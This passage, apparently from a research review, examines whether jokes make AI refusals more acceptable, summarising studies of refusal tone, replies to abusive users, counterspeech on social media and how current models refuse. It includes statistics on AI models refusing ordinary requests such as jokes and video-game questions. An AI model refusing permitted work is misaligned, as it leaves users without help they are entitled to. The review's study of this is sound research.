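Customers also know that companies sometimes make exceptions, so a shopper who misses the deadline can reasonably ask for the manager. If the clerk jokes about how fussy the rules are, asking again will seem more worthwhile. An assistant that makes fun of its own guidelines may also encourage users to repeat a request it has refused.

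Service researchers have mostly measured ratings and intentions, which don't show how often customers ask again after a joking refusal. A company that refuses late refunds by chat could test this by adding a light joke to a random half of its refusals and counting how many customers in each group ask again.

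## User studies of AI refusals

Few researchers have shown people a deliberately funny AI refusal. Qin and colleagues did, in the study that included the joke about fainting "creativity circuits". The reactions of their 22 creative writers are the closest available evidence of how users respond to a joke in an assistant's refusal.

Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. The chatbot first answered these as usual. It then refused them in five tones (standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational and criticizing), and in a sixth version that asked why the writer wanted help before refusing. Each writer therefore read at least 18 refusals and discussed what they liked and disliked about each.

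The jokes in the humorous refusal continued well past its opening line. It compared the request to "asking a toaster to DJ a wedding", added that this was "possible in theory", and offered "juicy alternatives to tickle your brain noodles". Saying "possible in theory" just after "I can't" is odd because it suggests that the chatbot could do the job after all. Otherwise, the content matched that of the other versions, which all gave two reasons for refusing and three things the writer could do without AI.

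### Tools, collaborators and provocateurs

The writers' preferences about tone varied with the role they wanted the AI to play. Some wanted a tool and preferred direct, neutral replies. One of them wanted the chatbot to complete its task without "saying a lot of useless things". Others wanted a collaborator and liked refusals that sounded like a caring friend. A few wanted a provocateur and said that a harsh refusal would make them want to prove they could manage alone.

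Qin and colleagues reported no separate result for humor. They reported reactions to broader features of language, such as metaphors and encouragement, and the romantic refusals were full of metaphors too. The humorous refusals were chatty and full of comic comparisons, the sort of language that people who wanted a tool found unnecessary. People who wanted a collaborator would presumably be more receptive to a joke.

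Writers' preferences could also change during a project. Some wanted encouragement while their ideas were still vague and a challenge later. Some liked figurative refusals when working on something poetic, because the refusal matched the mood of the scene. An assistant that has learned that a user enjoys jokes could therefore still joke at the wrong moment.

Tone mattered more to some writers than to others. One said that writers "won't be in the mood" to consider the reasons if the manner is wrong, while others accepted a refusal even though they disliked its manner. The researchers defined acceptance as willingness to think about when to use AI, rather than ignoring the refusal or getting around it, for example by switching to another AI system. Acceptance in this sense is close to whether a user will push again, but the researchers judged it from interviews and didn't observe anyone at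 work after a refusal.

The study is also limited because the researchers told participants beforehand that the chatbot would refuse, so that they wouldn't mistake a refusal for a malfunction. Ordinary users get no such warning, so the study can't show whether people recognize a joking refusal as a refusal. The requests were also harmless, so the study didn't test jokes about anything dangerous.

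### Partial help as an alternative to joking

A joke is meant to make a refusal more pleasant without giving the user any more of what they asked for. Another approach is to answer part of the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* compared partial answers with three kinds of refusal and with full answers, but not with jokes.

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each put two questions to each of four chatbots and rated the replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The researchers assigned a harmless motive for one question and a malicious one for the other. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are the study's estimated effects added to its baseline for a full answer.

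| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial help | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with a redirect | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial help lowered it by 1.41. The pattern for frustration was similar, so on these measures partial help avoided more than half of the bad feeling that a flat refusal causes. No experiment has found that adding a friendly joke to an assistant's refusal helps as much.

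The partial replies, however, were deliberately vague, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4o not to say that it was refusing. Participants rated these replies only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for the flat refusals. Many people apparently liked partial help because they didn't see it as a refusal. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a reply without refusing words can still count as a refusal if the reader can infer one, but readers may not be able to do so when the reply is vague enough.

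Partial help of this kind therefore has the same weakness as a joke-only reply. If the man who wants a forged doctor's note reads "Sick notes usually confirm that a doctor saw the patient and advised rest", he may be satisfied with the reply but still assume the assistant has misunderstood him, and ask it to write the note.

The obvious remedy is to refuse first and then help: "I won't write a forged doctor's note. Some employers don't ask for one after a single day off, so check your staff handbook." The experiment didn't test this. The closest version, a refusal with a redirect to related information, scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction than partial help. One explanation is that much of the benefit disappears once the assistant admits that it is refusing. Another is that an offer of "general resources" is less useful than actual information. The experiment can't separate these explanations,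 because the partial replies contained more information and were also less open about refusing.

The motive participants imagined having also affected their satisfaction. Partial help lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points when the motive was harmless and by 2.05 when it was malicious, perhaps because people who wanted to do harm needed the details and noticed they were missing. When the motive was malicious, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction even more, by 3.75 points. However, the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in role.

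The questions probably made flat refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use. The same wording had to suit both motives, so every question sounded innocent. One was "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Anyone who got "I can't answer that" in reply would be baffled as well as disappointed, whereas someone who asks for a forged note has less reason to be surprised.

### Reasons and alternatives

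*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial: a brief denial without a reason, a factual explanation, an opinion about why the request was unsuitable, and a diversion to something else. It tested the styles on requests that the model was technically unable to meet and on requests that its policies ruled out. People found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and they generally appreciated the diversion. Later researchers borrowed these styles, and Qin and colleagues included the last three in every one of their refusals.

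On Chatbot Arena, users type their own prompts, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons and used a trained classifier to find the refusals. Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, refusals that cited a technical limitation won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against normal answers.

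These figures exaggerate how much people dislike refusals in ordinary use, where no second model answers the same question. They also include many refusals that users probably found unnecessary. About 70% of the ethical refusals came after prompts that an automated safety filter did not flag, such as lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when the filter had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not.

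Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was also associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the user's prompt with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch suggests that people prefer refusals that address their request and offer reasons or alternatives. For technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

Pasch did not measure tone. A joke about the request might help by making a refusal longer and more specific, but longer refusals probably do better because of what the extra words contain. A joke such as "My handwriting is far too legible anyway" does not explain why the assistant refused or what the user could do instead.

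### How much tone adds

If reasons and alternatives account for much of what people like in a refusal, a joke may add little. The writers disagreed about which tone was best but fairly consistently wanted both an explanation and an alternative, which suggests that content matters to nearly everyone and tone is more a matter of taste. Similarly, in experiments with film recommendations and voice assistants, friendly jokes made no measurable difference to average satisfaction.

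But an average can hide strong reactions in both directions, and tone does matter in some settings. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to tell a chatbot about a plan that went against good advice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. The chatbot tried to change their minds in one of three styles. The direct version said what they should and shouldn't do. The polite version said things like "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". In the third style, "verbal leakage", the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, for example by calling the person's dinner "eh, less nutritious".

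| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Replies stating a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% |

The first three columns are average ratings, and the first two measure reactance. The polite chatbot caused the least reactance and was the most persuasive, though some people found it bland. One person who got the direct version wanted to "watch TV just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew the advice was right.

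Verbal leakage is the closest of the three styles to a joke. One participant called it "funny and disarming", while another found it "more like a comedic routine than anything" and wasn't convinced. These comments sum up the arguments for and against joking, but they are only two people's opinions. Verbal leakage also differs from light humor, such as a joke about the assistant's handwriting, because it pokes fun at the user's own choice and so gives the user more to resent. Several people thought it sarcastic or rude, which may explain why it caused as much anger as the direct style.

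None of these messages was a refusal, which matters most for the polite version. It could include "I respect your choice" because people remained free to eat the burger. An assistant that refuses to forge a note can respect the user's wish for a day off, but the assistant decides whether to forge the note. Some of the benefit of politeness in this experiment may have come from leaving people free to choose, and a refusal that implied the same freedom would mislead the user.

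Cox and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues on turning down a friend's request. People saw refusals with softer words such as "could" and "may" as polite, but the wording did not necessarily deter them from making the same request again. This is one of the few results on repeated requests, and it suggests that a refusal can be easier to hear without being more effective. The same could easily be true of a refusal that includes a joke.

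Research on robots gives a reason to be especially careful with jokes when refusing a serious request. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, argued that a robot's refusal should be more face-threatening when the requested wrong is more serious. In their experiment, people liked a robot less when its refusal did not match the gravity of the command, and could find it too polite, too direct or too harsh. They did not test jokes, but a joke makes a refusal milder, so it might suit a refusal to help with a prank but seem badly out of place in a refusal to help with an assault.

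Mott and colleagues asked people how a robot should respond to an inappropriate request and found that they generally preferred direct, formal responses to indirect, informal ones. By that standard, a joke with a clear no is at least direct, but a reply that is only a joke is neither direct nor formal. However, the responses people say a robot should give may not be the ones that work on them when they make the request themselves.

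### What happens after the first reply

In most of these studies, participants read and rated a reply but could not repeat the request, so the results can't show whether any style of refusal encourages people to try again. *Let Them Down Easy!* acknowledges that its single exchanges don't capture how a real conversation develops. Pasch deliberately excluded longer conversations, partly because they might contain attempts to get around a model's limits. This made the votes easier to interpret, but it removed the behavior that people who distrust joking refusals worry about.

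Immediate ratings may also differ from how people judge a refusal later. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health. Participants read examples of refusals, taken mainly from news reports and Reddit, and rated their likely effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. This suggests that a refusal that scores badly at first may look less bad after a few weeks, but participants were predicting other people's experiences, so the ratings don't show that hurt feelings fade.

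Based on follow-up interviews with 16 of these people, Tang and colleagues treat a refusal as a process that begins with what the user expects of the assistant and continues after the conversation. A joke could therefore hurt more after an hour of sympathetic conversation than in reply to an opening request.

Records of real conversations are the best way to learn what users do after a refusal. But models refuse some requests far more often than others, and people who ask for bomb instructions probably differ from people who ask for recipes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addresses this problem by using the randomness in how models choose their words. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. If the difference is mostly chance, comparing what users do next in the two cases shows the effect of the refusal itself.

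Kireyev applied this method to 15 models in two large collections of chat logs and checked whether each user wrote again after the first reply. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and for GPT-4.1-mini the estimated drop was 0.2 points.

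A user who stops writing is a loss for an app that wants to keep its customers. When an assistant is holding a boundary, though, that user may have accepted the answer or gone to another assistant to ask for the same thing. Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation, so the logs don't show which happened.

Whether users write again after a refusal is just as ambiguous. With GPT-3.5-turbo, users in one dataset seemed about 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect or even a drop. Kireyev traced the apparent increase to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. A simple measure of engagement doesn't distinguish these retries from enthusiasm.

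Measuring engagement could make joking refusals look better than they are. In an invented example, 50 of 100 users write again after a plain refusal, 20 to repeat the request and 30 to ask for something else. After a joking refusal, 60 write again, 35 to repeat the request and 25 to ask for something else. The joke raises engagement by 10 percentage points, but 15 more users repeat the request and 5 fewer move on to another task.

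The wording of a single reply can affect whether people keep writing. Kireyev mentions experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025) on companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend. When the app answered a user's goodbye with an emotionally manipulative message, people engaged with it more afterwards. A playful refusal might likewise keep people talking about the thing they can't have, although a light joke isn't manipulation, and the users in these experiments were trying to leave, not asking for something forbidden.

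Kireyev did not distinguish refusals by tone, but says the method would work for any feature of a reply that varies by chance, such as its length or how much it hedges. Humor could be such a feature. A company whose assistant sometimes jokes when it refuses could compare its joking and plain refusals of nearly identical requests by sorting users' next messages into repeated requests, reworded requests, insults and new topics. It would have to match the requests for tone as well as subject, because an assistant is more likely to joke with a user who is already joking, and that user may be more likely to ask again however the assistant refuses.

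## Jokes in reply to abuse and insults

Most user studies of refusals end once people have rated a reply, but several studies of abuse recorded what real people did next. People who push again after a reply to abuse do so with another insult or sexual remark, which researchers can count. However, the large trial with a deployed assistant didn't test jokes, and the trials that did took place on social media, where the reply came from a stranger and other people could read it.

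### How onlookers rate a joking reply

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, started with 600,000 conversations with American customers, about 5% of which contained abuse. They condensed the abuse, which was mostly sexual, into 109 typical remarks and put these to Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana and other chatbots. They sorted the 2,441 replies by type and had 472 paid online workers rate how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows seven of the twelve types rated.

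| Type of reply | Example | All raters | Aged 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 | 0.485 |
| No answer | Silence | 0.445 | 0.440 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime" (to "Talk dirty to me") | 0.429 | 0.308 |
| Telling the user off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 | 0.437 |
| Humorous refusal | "You got the wrong type of assistant." | 0.406 | 0.349 |
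| Flirting | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.344 | 0.369 |
| Insulting back | A slur in return | 0.341 | 0.364 |

Polite refusal scored highest overall, among both men and women, and in every age group. But its lead over humorous refusal was only 0.074, less than half the typical spread of scores within either type. Scores for jokes and humorous refusals did not differ significantly.

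Neither type of joking reply includes a clear refusal. With "You got the wrong type of assistant", the user has to infer that the assistant is declining, whereas the polite example almost states it. With "Dirt, grime", the assistant pretends to obey the request, which makes it a joke-only reply. The raters may therefore have preferred polite refusals because they were serious or because they were clearer, and the scores don't distinguish between the two reasons.

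Joking was also hard to distinguish from flirting. A reply counted as a joke if it was funny without encouraging more harassment, and as flirting if it might encourage more. "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing" is mild and mocks nobody, but it keeps the conversation on the assistant's clothes. If a developer asks for light humor, the assistant could easily answer a sexual remark this way.

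### Age and the kind of abuse

Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last of twelve response types, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second, with a score of 0.445. Cercas Curry and Rieser conclude that older people find jokes highly inappropriate as a response to harassment.

But the exact ranking is doubtful. The age comparison covers only 190 raters, roughly 70 of them in the oldest group. That group rated jokes below both flirting and insulting the user back, and it seems unlikely that many people find the joke "Dirt, grime" less acceptable at work than a slur. The researchers tested many differences without correcting for the number of tests, so some of their significant results may be due to chance. Still, the oldest raters also scored humorous refusals low, which makes it more plausible that they generally dislike joking in these situations.

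The ratings for jokes also varied with the kind of abuse. Jokes ranked second as replies to questions about the assistant's gender or sexuality, such as "Are you gay?" (0.440), fourth as replies to sexual demands (0.432), and eighth as replies to sexual comments such as "I'm horny" (0.396). None of the chatbots answered a sexual insult with a joke, so jokes have no score there, but humorous refusals of such insults scored 0.424.

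The second finding could be more useful to an assistant than the first, because the assistant has the user's message but seldom has their age. A question about the assistant's gender may be simple curiosity, and a light answer does little harm, but a string of sexual comments is less likely to be innocent.

### Why a rating is not behavior

Cercas Curry and Rieser compare their method to an "overhearer experiment", in which people judge a conversation they took no part in. The raters had not abused anyone and had no reason to reply. A rater might think "Dirt, grime" neatly deflects "Talk dirty to me", while the man who typed the request might enjoy the joke and try something cruder to see how the assistant replies. The workplace standard also favors formal replies, which may be sensible at work but is little evidence of what stops abuse.

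Asking volunteers to act as abusers doesn't solve the problem. Cercas Curry and Rieser point out that participants in Chin and Yi's experiment insulted the system because the researchers had told them to. Another team piloted a similar setup and found the conversations unnatural. Someone told to be rude can stop when the instructions end, whatever the system says.

### The UNESCO criticism

Some people object to playful replies even if they work. According to Cercas Curry and Rieser, a 2019 UNESCO report on gender bias in digital assistants criticized assistants that present as female for often answering abuse in a submissive and flirtatious way, which reinforces the idea that women are subservient. In Cercas Curry and Rieser's own data, the commercial assistants of 2018 rarely refused politely. Cortana did so 17% of the time and Alexa 2%, and these products more often played along, joked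 or said they didn't know.

The criticism is mainly about flirting and submission, and light humor need not involve either. But a joke can still present harassment as something a good-natured woman laughs off, as many bar and restaurant workers feel they have to. If a user learns this from an assistant with a female voice, the harm falls on women he meets later, so it could occur even if few users harass the assistant again.

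This objection is weaker for a text-based assistant with no gendered name or voice, and it barely applies when a user calls the assistant useless for getting a date wrong. It matters most when a female-voiced assistant jokes in reply to a sexual remark, which is also when joking is hardest to keep separate from flirting.

### What abusive users did next

Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, tested replies on people who were abusive of their own accord. Their chatbot competed in the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams. Anyone with an Alexa device could say "let's chat" and reach one of the competing bots at random. Between May and August 2020, the team collected 13,276 conversations in which a user said something offensive. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

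When the bot detected an offensive remark, it chose one type of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. The table shows how often users then re-offended.

| Reply | Example | Re-offense rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Polite avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Confrontation with a redirect | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a new topic | 47% |
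| Polite avoidance with a redirect | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Empathy with a redirect | "If I could talk about it I would", then a new topic | 43% |

Adding a question about music to the polite reply roughly halved the re-offense rate. Users who did offend again did so after about seven turns on average, compared with one turn after the polite reply alone. Those who didn't offend again talked for another 13 or 14 turns when asked about music, but only about one when they weren't.

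A redirect such as the question about musicians may work partly because it gives the user something else to say. After "I'd rather not talk about that," he has to think of the next subject himself, and he may well return to the one he just raised. The redirect is useful, but a change of subject doesn't show that he accepted the boundary or regretted the remark.

The bot also addressed some users by name. Polite avoidance with a name and a redirect had the lowest re-offense rate, at 41%. However, the bot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and those users may have been more cooperative to begin with. Without a redirect, using a name didn't help, and the re-offense rate was 94%.

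### What the Alexa trial suggests about jokes

The team wanted to test jokes but couldn't, because the competition rules required them to keep customers satisfied. So their results can only suggest what a joke would do.

Tone made little difference once the bot had changed the subject. The polite, confrontational and empathetic replies had re-offense rates within four percentage points of one another, whereas adding the redirect to the polite reply lowered the rate by 45 points. The small advantage of empathy would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing several differences at once. If a joke has an effect of similar size, an experiment would need more than 3,000 conversations with each version to have a good chance of detecting it, and Li, Soylu and Manning had about 1,800.

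Users re-offended no more often after the empathetic reply than after the firmer ones, even though its wording sounds negotiable. "If I could talk about it I would" suggests that the bot is willing but something is stopping it, which might lead users to keep pressing. The result is a little reassuring about jokes, since the main worry about them is also that they make a refusal sound open to discussion. But the same reply also introduced a new topic, so the trial doesn't show how users would respond to the friendly words alone.

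After a joke-only reply, the assistant usually does wait for the user to respond. "Dirt, grime" offers no other subject, so the user's easiest response is to answer the joke. The poor result for "Why did you say that?" is also a reason to avoid jokes about the insult itself. Li, Soylu and Manning had hoped the question would make people reflect, but it mostly invited them to repeat themselves. A joke about the insult keeps attention on it in much the same way.

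These results favor a reply that first refuses clearly and then uses any joke to change the subject, such as "I won't talk about that. I'm much better company on the subject of music, so who's your favorite musician?" Nobody has tested whether this works better than the same reply without the joke.

The trial also bears on the UNESCO criticism. Li, Soylu and Manning worried that a female-voiced bot that politely changes the subject could teach users that their offenses go unnoticed. But in their data, telling users that a remark was inappropriate and then changing the subject didn't measurably raise the re-offense rate, so developers who want the assistant to object openly don't seem to risk more abuse by doing it this way.

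All this concerns abuse, and a redirect may work less well when a user wants something specific. Someone who makes a crude remark to a smart speaker may be bored and just as happy to talk about music. Someone who needs a forged doctor's note will probably still want it after the assistant asks about his favorite musician.

### How current assistants answer repeated abuse

Today's assistants are far more capable than the 2020 bot, and they are often in the middle of a task when the abuse begins. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request about code, facts, planning or writing. Over five messages, the simulated user became frustrated, then insulting, and finally persistently abusive. The researchers ran 48 conversations with each assistant, half in English and half in Chinese,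 and used three other AI models to classify the replies.

By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended half of its conversations, usually with a short line such as "I will leave the conversation here". GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 31%, and four of the eight assistants never did. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's behavior in 98% of its final replies and always offered further help, but it did task-related work in only 15%. Grok 4.5 objected in 75% and did task-related work in 92%.

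Replies like Grok's resemble the redirect, because they give the user something to discuss other than the assistant's failings. They may suit an angry user even better than a question about music, since they return to the unfinished task, which is often what made him angry. But the simulated user sent the same five messages whatever the assistant wrote, so the experiment can't show whether returning to the task calms anyone.

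Guey and colleagues did not record humor, so their results don't show how often these assistants joke with abusive users. They do show that replies can differ greatly in substance, even apart from tone. A joke in a reply that ends the conversation would serve a different purpose from a joke in one that fixes the user's code.

### Jokes in reply to racist posts

Researchers have tested jokes as a form of "counterspeech", which means answering hateful social media posts instead of deleting them. This is further from an AI refusal than the Alexa trial was, because a stranger who answers a racist post isn't declining a request and can't withhold anything from its author. But the researchers measured whether people posted abuse again after a humorous reply, and that is the outcome that matters for an assistant facing abuse.

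*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. The researchers assigned 284 of them to a humorous reply, which was a picture of an animal getting in the way of something, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting". They assigned another 269 to a warning that friends and family could see the post, and 259 to an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The other 538 got no reply.

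Neither humor nor warnings had a significant effect on any of the six outcomes, which included deleting the original post and posting more hate over the next four weeks. People assigned to the empathetic reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the post and sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average. The drop in later tweets narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, as did the rise in deletions after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

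The animal picture is a fair example of light humor combined with a plain instruction, since it asked the person to stop and didn't mock them much. Its failure is evidence against the idea that a friendly joke improves people's conduct. But the joke may have had an effect too small for this experiment to detect, and there is no sign in the result that it provoked more hate.

Later experiments left humor out, so they haven't settled the matter. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) tested replies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. The tweet was deleted by 5.1% of senders who got no reply, 6.6% of those who got a message of disapproval (not a significant difference), and 8.7% of those who were asked to see things from the other side. None of the replies significantly changed how much hate people posted over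 the next four weeks. Of the 418 answers from senders, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

The evidence on warnings conflicts. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024) describes a field experiment in which standard warnings about consequences significantly reduced hate speech, unlike those in the study by Hangartner and colleagues. Replies that a language model tailored to each post were ineffective and may have made things worse. The experiment didn't include jokes, but it gives some reason to doubt that an assistant would do better by writing a new joke for each insult than by using a short standard reply.

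### Where humor seemed to help

*A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025) reviewed the research on 25 ways of answering hostile posts and found mixed results for humor. One study of online gaming found that joking eased hostility and helped hold a community together. But players who joke with one another usually share an interest and may meet again, so they have a reason to get along, which an abusive stranger lacks.

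The review also covers an experiment by Choquette, Bédard and Ben Ismail (2024), in *Is humour effective in combating hate speech?*, which compared a humorous one-minute video with a serious one. The humorous video was no better at reducing harmful attitudes or encouraging better behavior online. In some cases it made people quicker to react to hateful content, which could escalate an argument.

The most favorable evidence comes from *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018. Sarcasm, which included irony and cynicism, consistently preceded less hate and less toxic language in the rest of a discussion. Stating an opinion without insults did better still, and it worked at every level the researchers examined, from single replies to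 whole days.

Lasser and colleagues found the most consistent benefit of sarcasm in whole discussions, where hate can decline because the hateful person has left or calmer people have joined. An assistant talks with only one person, so the effect of a single reply is more relevant. The researchers also didn't choose who received sarcasm, so the discussions that contained it may have differed in other ways. Sarcasm is also different from light humor, and a sarcastic reply that works in a public political quarrel could easily provoke a user who is alone with an assistant.

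### Memes in reply to insults

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. Their program detected personal insults, and their bots sent some of the people who had posted them one of seven kinds of reply, including memes (funny pictures or short animations about respect or staying calm). A comparison group got no reply.

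The table shows how other Reddit users reacted to the replies and what the insulters did afterwards. Karma is a score based on upvotes and downvotes, and the karma figures show how much higher each kind of reply scored than an apology.

| Reply | Karma compared with an apology | Average insults in the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Meme | +2.78 | 1.17 |
| Staying out of it ("abandon thread") | +2.71 | 1.24 |
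| Soothing ("do you need a hug?") | +1.57 | 1.25 |
| Appreciation ("I love this sub when we stay friendly") | +1.55 | 1.24 |
| Confrontation ("stop fighting in here") | +1.35 | 1.28 |
| Compromise ("can't we agree to disagree?") | +1.31 | 1.18 |
| Apology ("I'm sorry this conversation got so dark") | 0 | 1.20 |
| No reply | – | 1.14 |

Of the seven kinds of reply, memes earned the most karma, just ahead of replies that urged everyone to stay out of the argument. Memes were also followed by the fewest insults, but people who got no reply posted slightly fewer. These are simple averages, so a few people who posted dozens of insults could shift them.

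Hemphill and colleagues also compared people with similar histories of insulting others. They write that people who received a meme later posted more insults, but that insults made up a smaller proportion of their comments. Their tables support both statements only for people who already insulted others often. For people who had posted no insults in the previous month, a meme made no significant difference to either measure.

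For someone whose earlier comments were 10% insults, the model of insult counts predicts about 21% more insults after a meme than after no reply. The model of insult proportions predicts that the share of that person's comments that are insults would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. Both could be true if the person commented more overall. But the first model covers 9,229 people and the second covers 23,756, so the two results may describe different groups.

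The same problem affects appreciation, which the paper presents as the most effective reply. In the model of the number of insults, appreciation reduced insults only among people for whom insults made up more than about 5% of earlier comments. The model predicts an increase among people who had rarely or never insulted anyone.

Hemphill and colleagues say they did not aim to formally test individual strategies, because the sample was too small for the variation they expected. Each kind of reply went to between 258 and 509 people. The experiment therefore can't establish whether memes work better or worse than a serious reply. Also, most of the memes were sarcastic and made fun of the argument, so they are only a rough guide to light humor.

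It is clearer that getting a reply of any kind did not change whether people posted another insult in the following week. If a single message from a stranger has so little effect, we shouldn't expect its tone to matter much.

### Pleasing the audience without changing the offender

A reply that makes people laugh can spread widely without changing anyone's behavior. On Reddit, a reply's karma was a poor guide to how its recipient behaved afterward. Replies that urged people to stay out of the argument earned almost as much karma as memes, but their recipients went on to post about as many insults as people who got soothing replies, which were less popular. Schirch and colleagues make a similar complaint about counterspeech campaigns, many of which measure success by how many people saw or liked a message.

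Readers and the offender want different things from a joking reply to an insult, as onlookers and the customer do when a company jokes about a rude complaint. A reader who dislikes the insult may enjoy a witty reply and feel less alone in objecting. The offender gets attention and perhaps a chance to show off with a better line.

On social media, a reply that wins over readers might eventually affect the sender too. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, hateful tweets got about two likes each when nobody replied, and 0.9 when someone asked the sender to consider the other side. Losing that approval may discourage the sender from posting similar tweets again.

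An assistant's private conversation has no outside audience, so approval from crowd workers or Reddit users matters mainly if someone publishes the exchange or the developer cares how the assistant would look in a screenshot. The abusive user may like the joke and rate the reply highly, then send another insult hoping for another joke.

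## How current assistants refuse, and what happens when a model is trained to joke

People who turn down an invitation usually hesitate, soften the answer and give a reason. AI models mostly don't do this when they refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models and found that 90% of the refusals were explicit. About 3% opened with an explanation that delayed the refusal, and none contained a hedge such as "I may not be able to do it".

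The requests covered 14 kinds of harm, from defamation to weapons. About a third came from real chatbot conversations and the rest from a standard safety test. The models included GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and smaller models that anyone can download. Four models answered every request twice, with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, bringing the total to 3,200 replies. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by hand and then had GPT-5.5 label the whole set. GPT-5.5 matched the human label for whether a refusal was explicit in 76 of 77 cases.

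The models refused 77% of the time and complied at least partly 21% of the time. In most of the remaining 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the reply, so the user would have received no text.

Li and colleagues did not code humor, so their results don't show how often models joke while refusing. But their scheme counts a refusal as implicit if it never negates the requested action, so joke-only replies made up at most about 10% of all refusals, or 6% of Grok 4.20's. The real share is probably much lower, because the implicit group also includes serious replies such as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it". Jokes that come with a clear no count as explicit refusals, so the results don't set a similar limit on how common they are.

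### Refusals that disapprove more than they apologize

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Li and colleagues found no lasting rise in other friendly gestures to replace the apologies. But on average, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% gave some.

Few refusals now show goodwill in any other way, which leaves room for a joke. But the joke would have to fit the rest of the reply, which is often stern. In more than half of their refusals, most of the models told the user that the request was wrong. A quip about handwriting after "That would be illegal and harmful" could easily sound like a sneer.

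The reasons models give for refusing also don't match the usual assistant joke. Ethics was the main reason in 70% of refusals, and 23% gave no reason. Only 19 of 2,461 refusals were based on a claim that the model was unable to help. A developer who asks for funny refusals and gets lines about fainting "creativity circuits" has therefore brought back an excuse that models had nearly stopped using.

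Friendliness can also backfire. When someone asked how to cause the most damage with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern implies that something is wrong with the user and may provoke them to contest the refusal. A joke also depends on the user taking it as kindly meant.

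The researchers sent each request on its own through a developer interface, without the instructions a company might add to give its app a personality. They also used only harmful requests. Models may joke more in a consumer app, or when a user asks for something impossible but harmless.

### What Anthropic wants from a refusal

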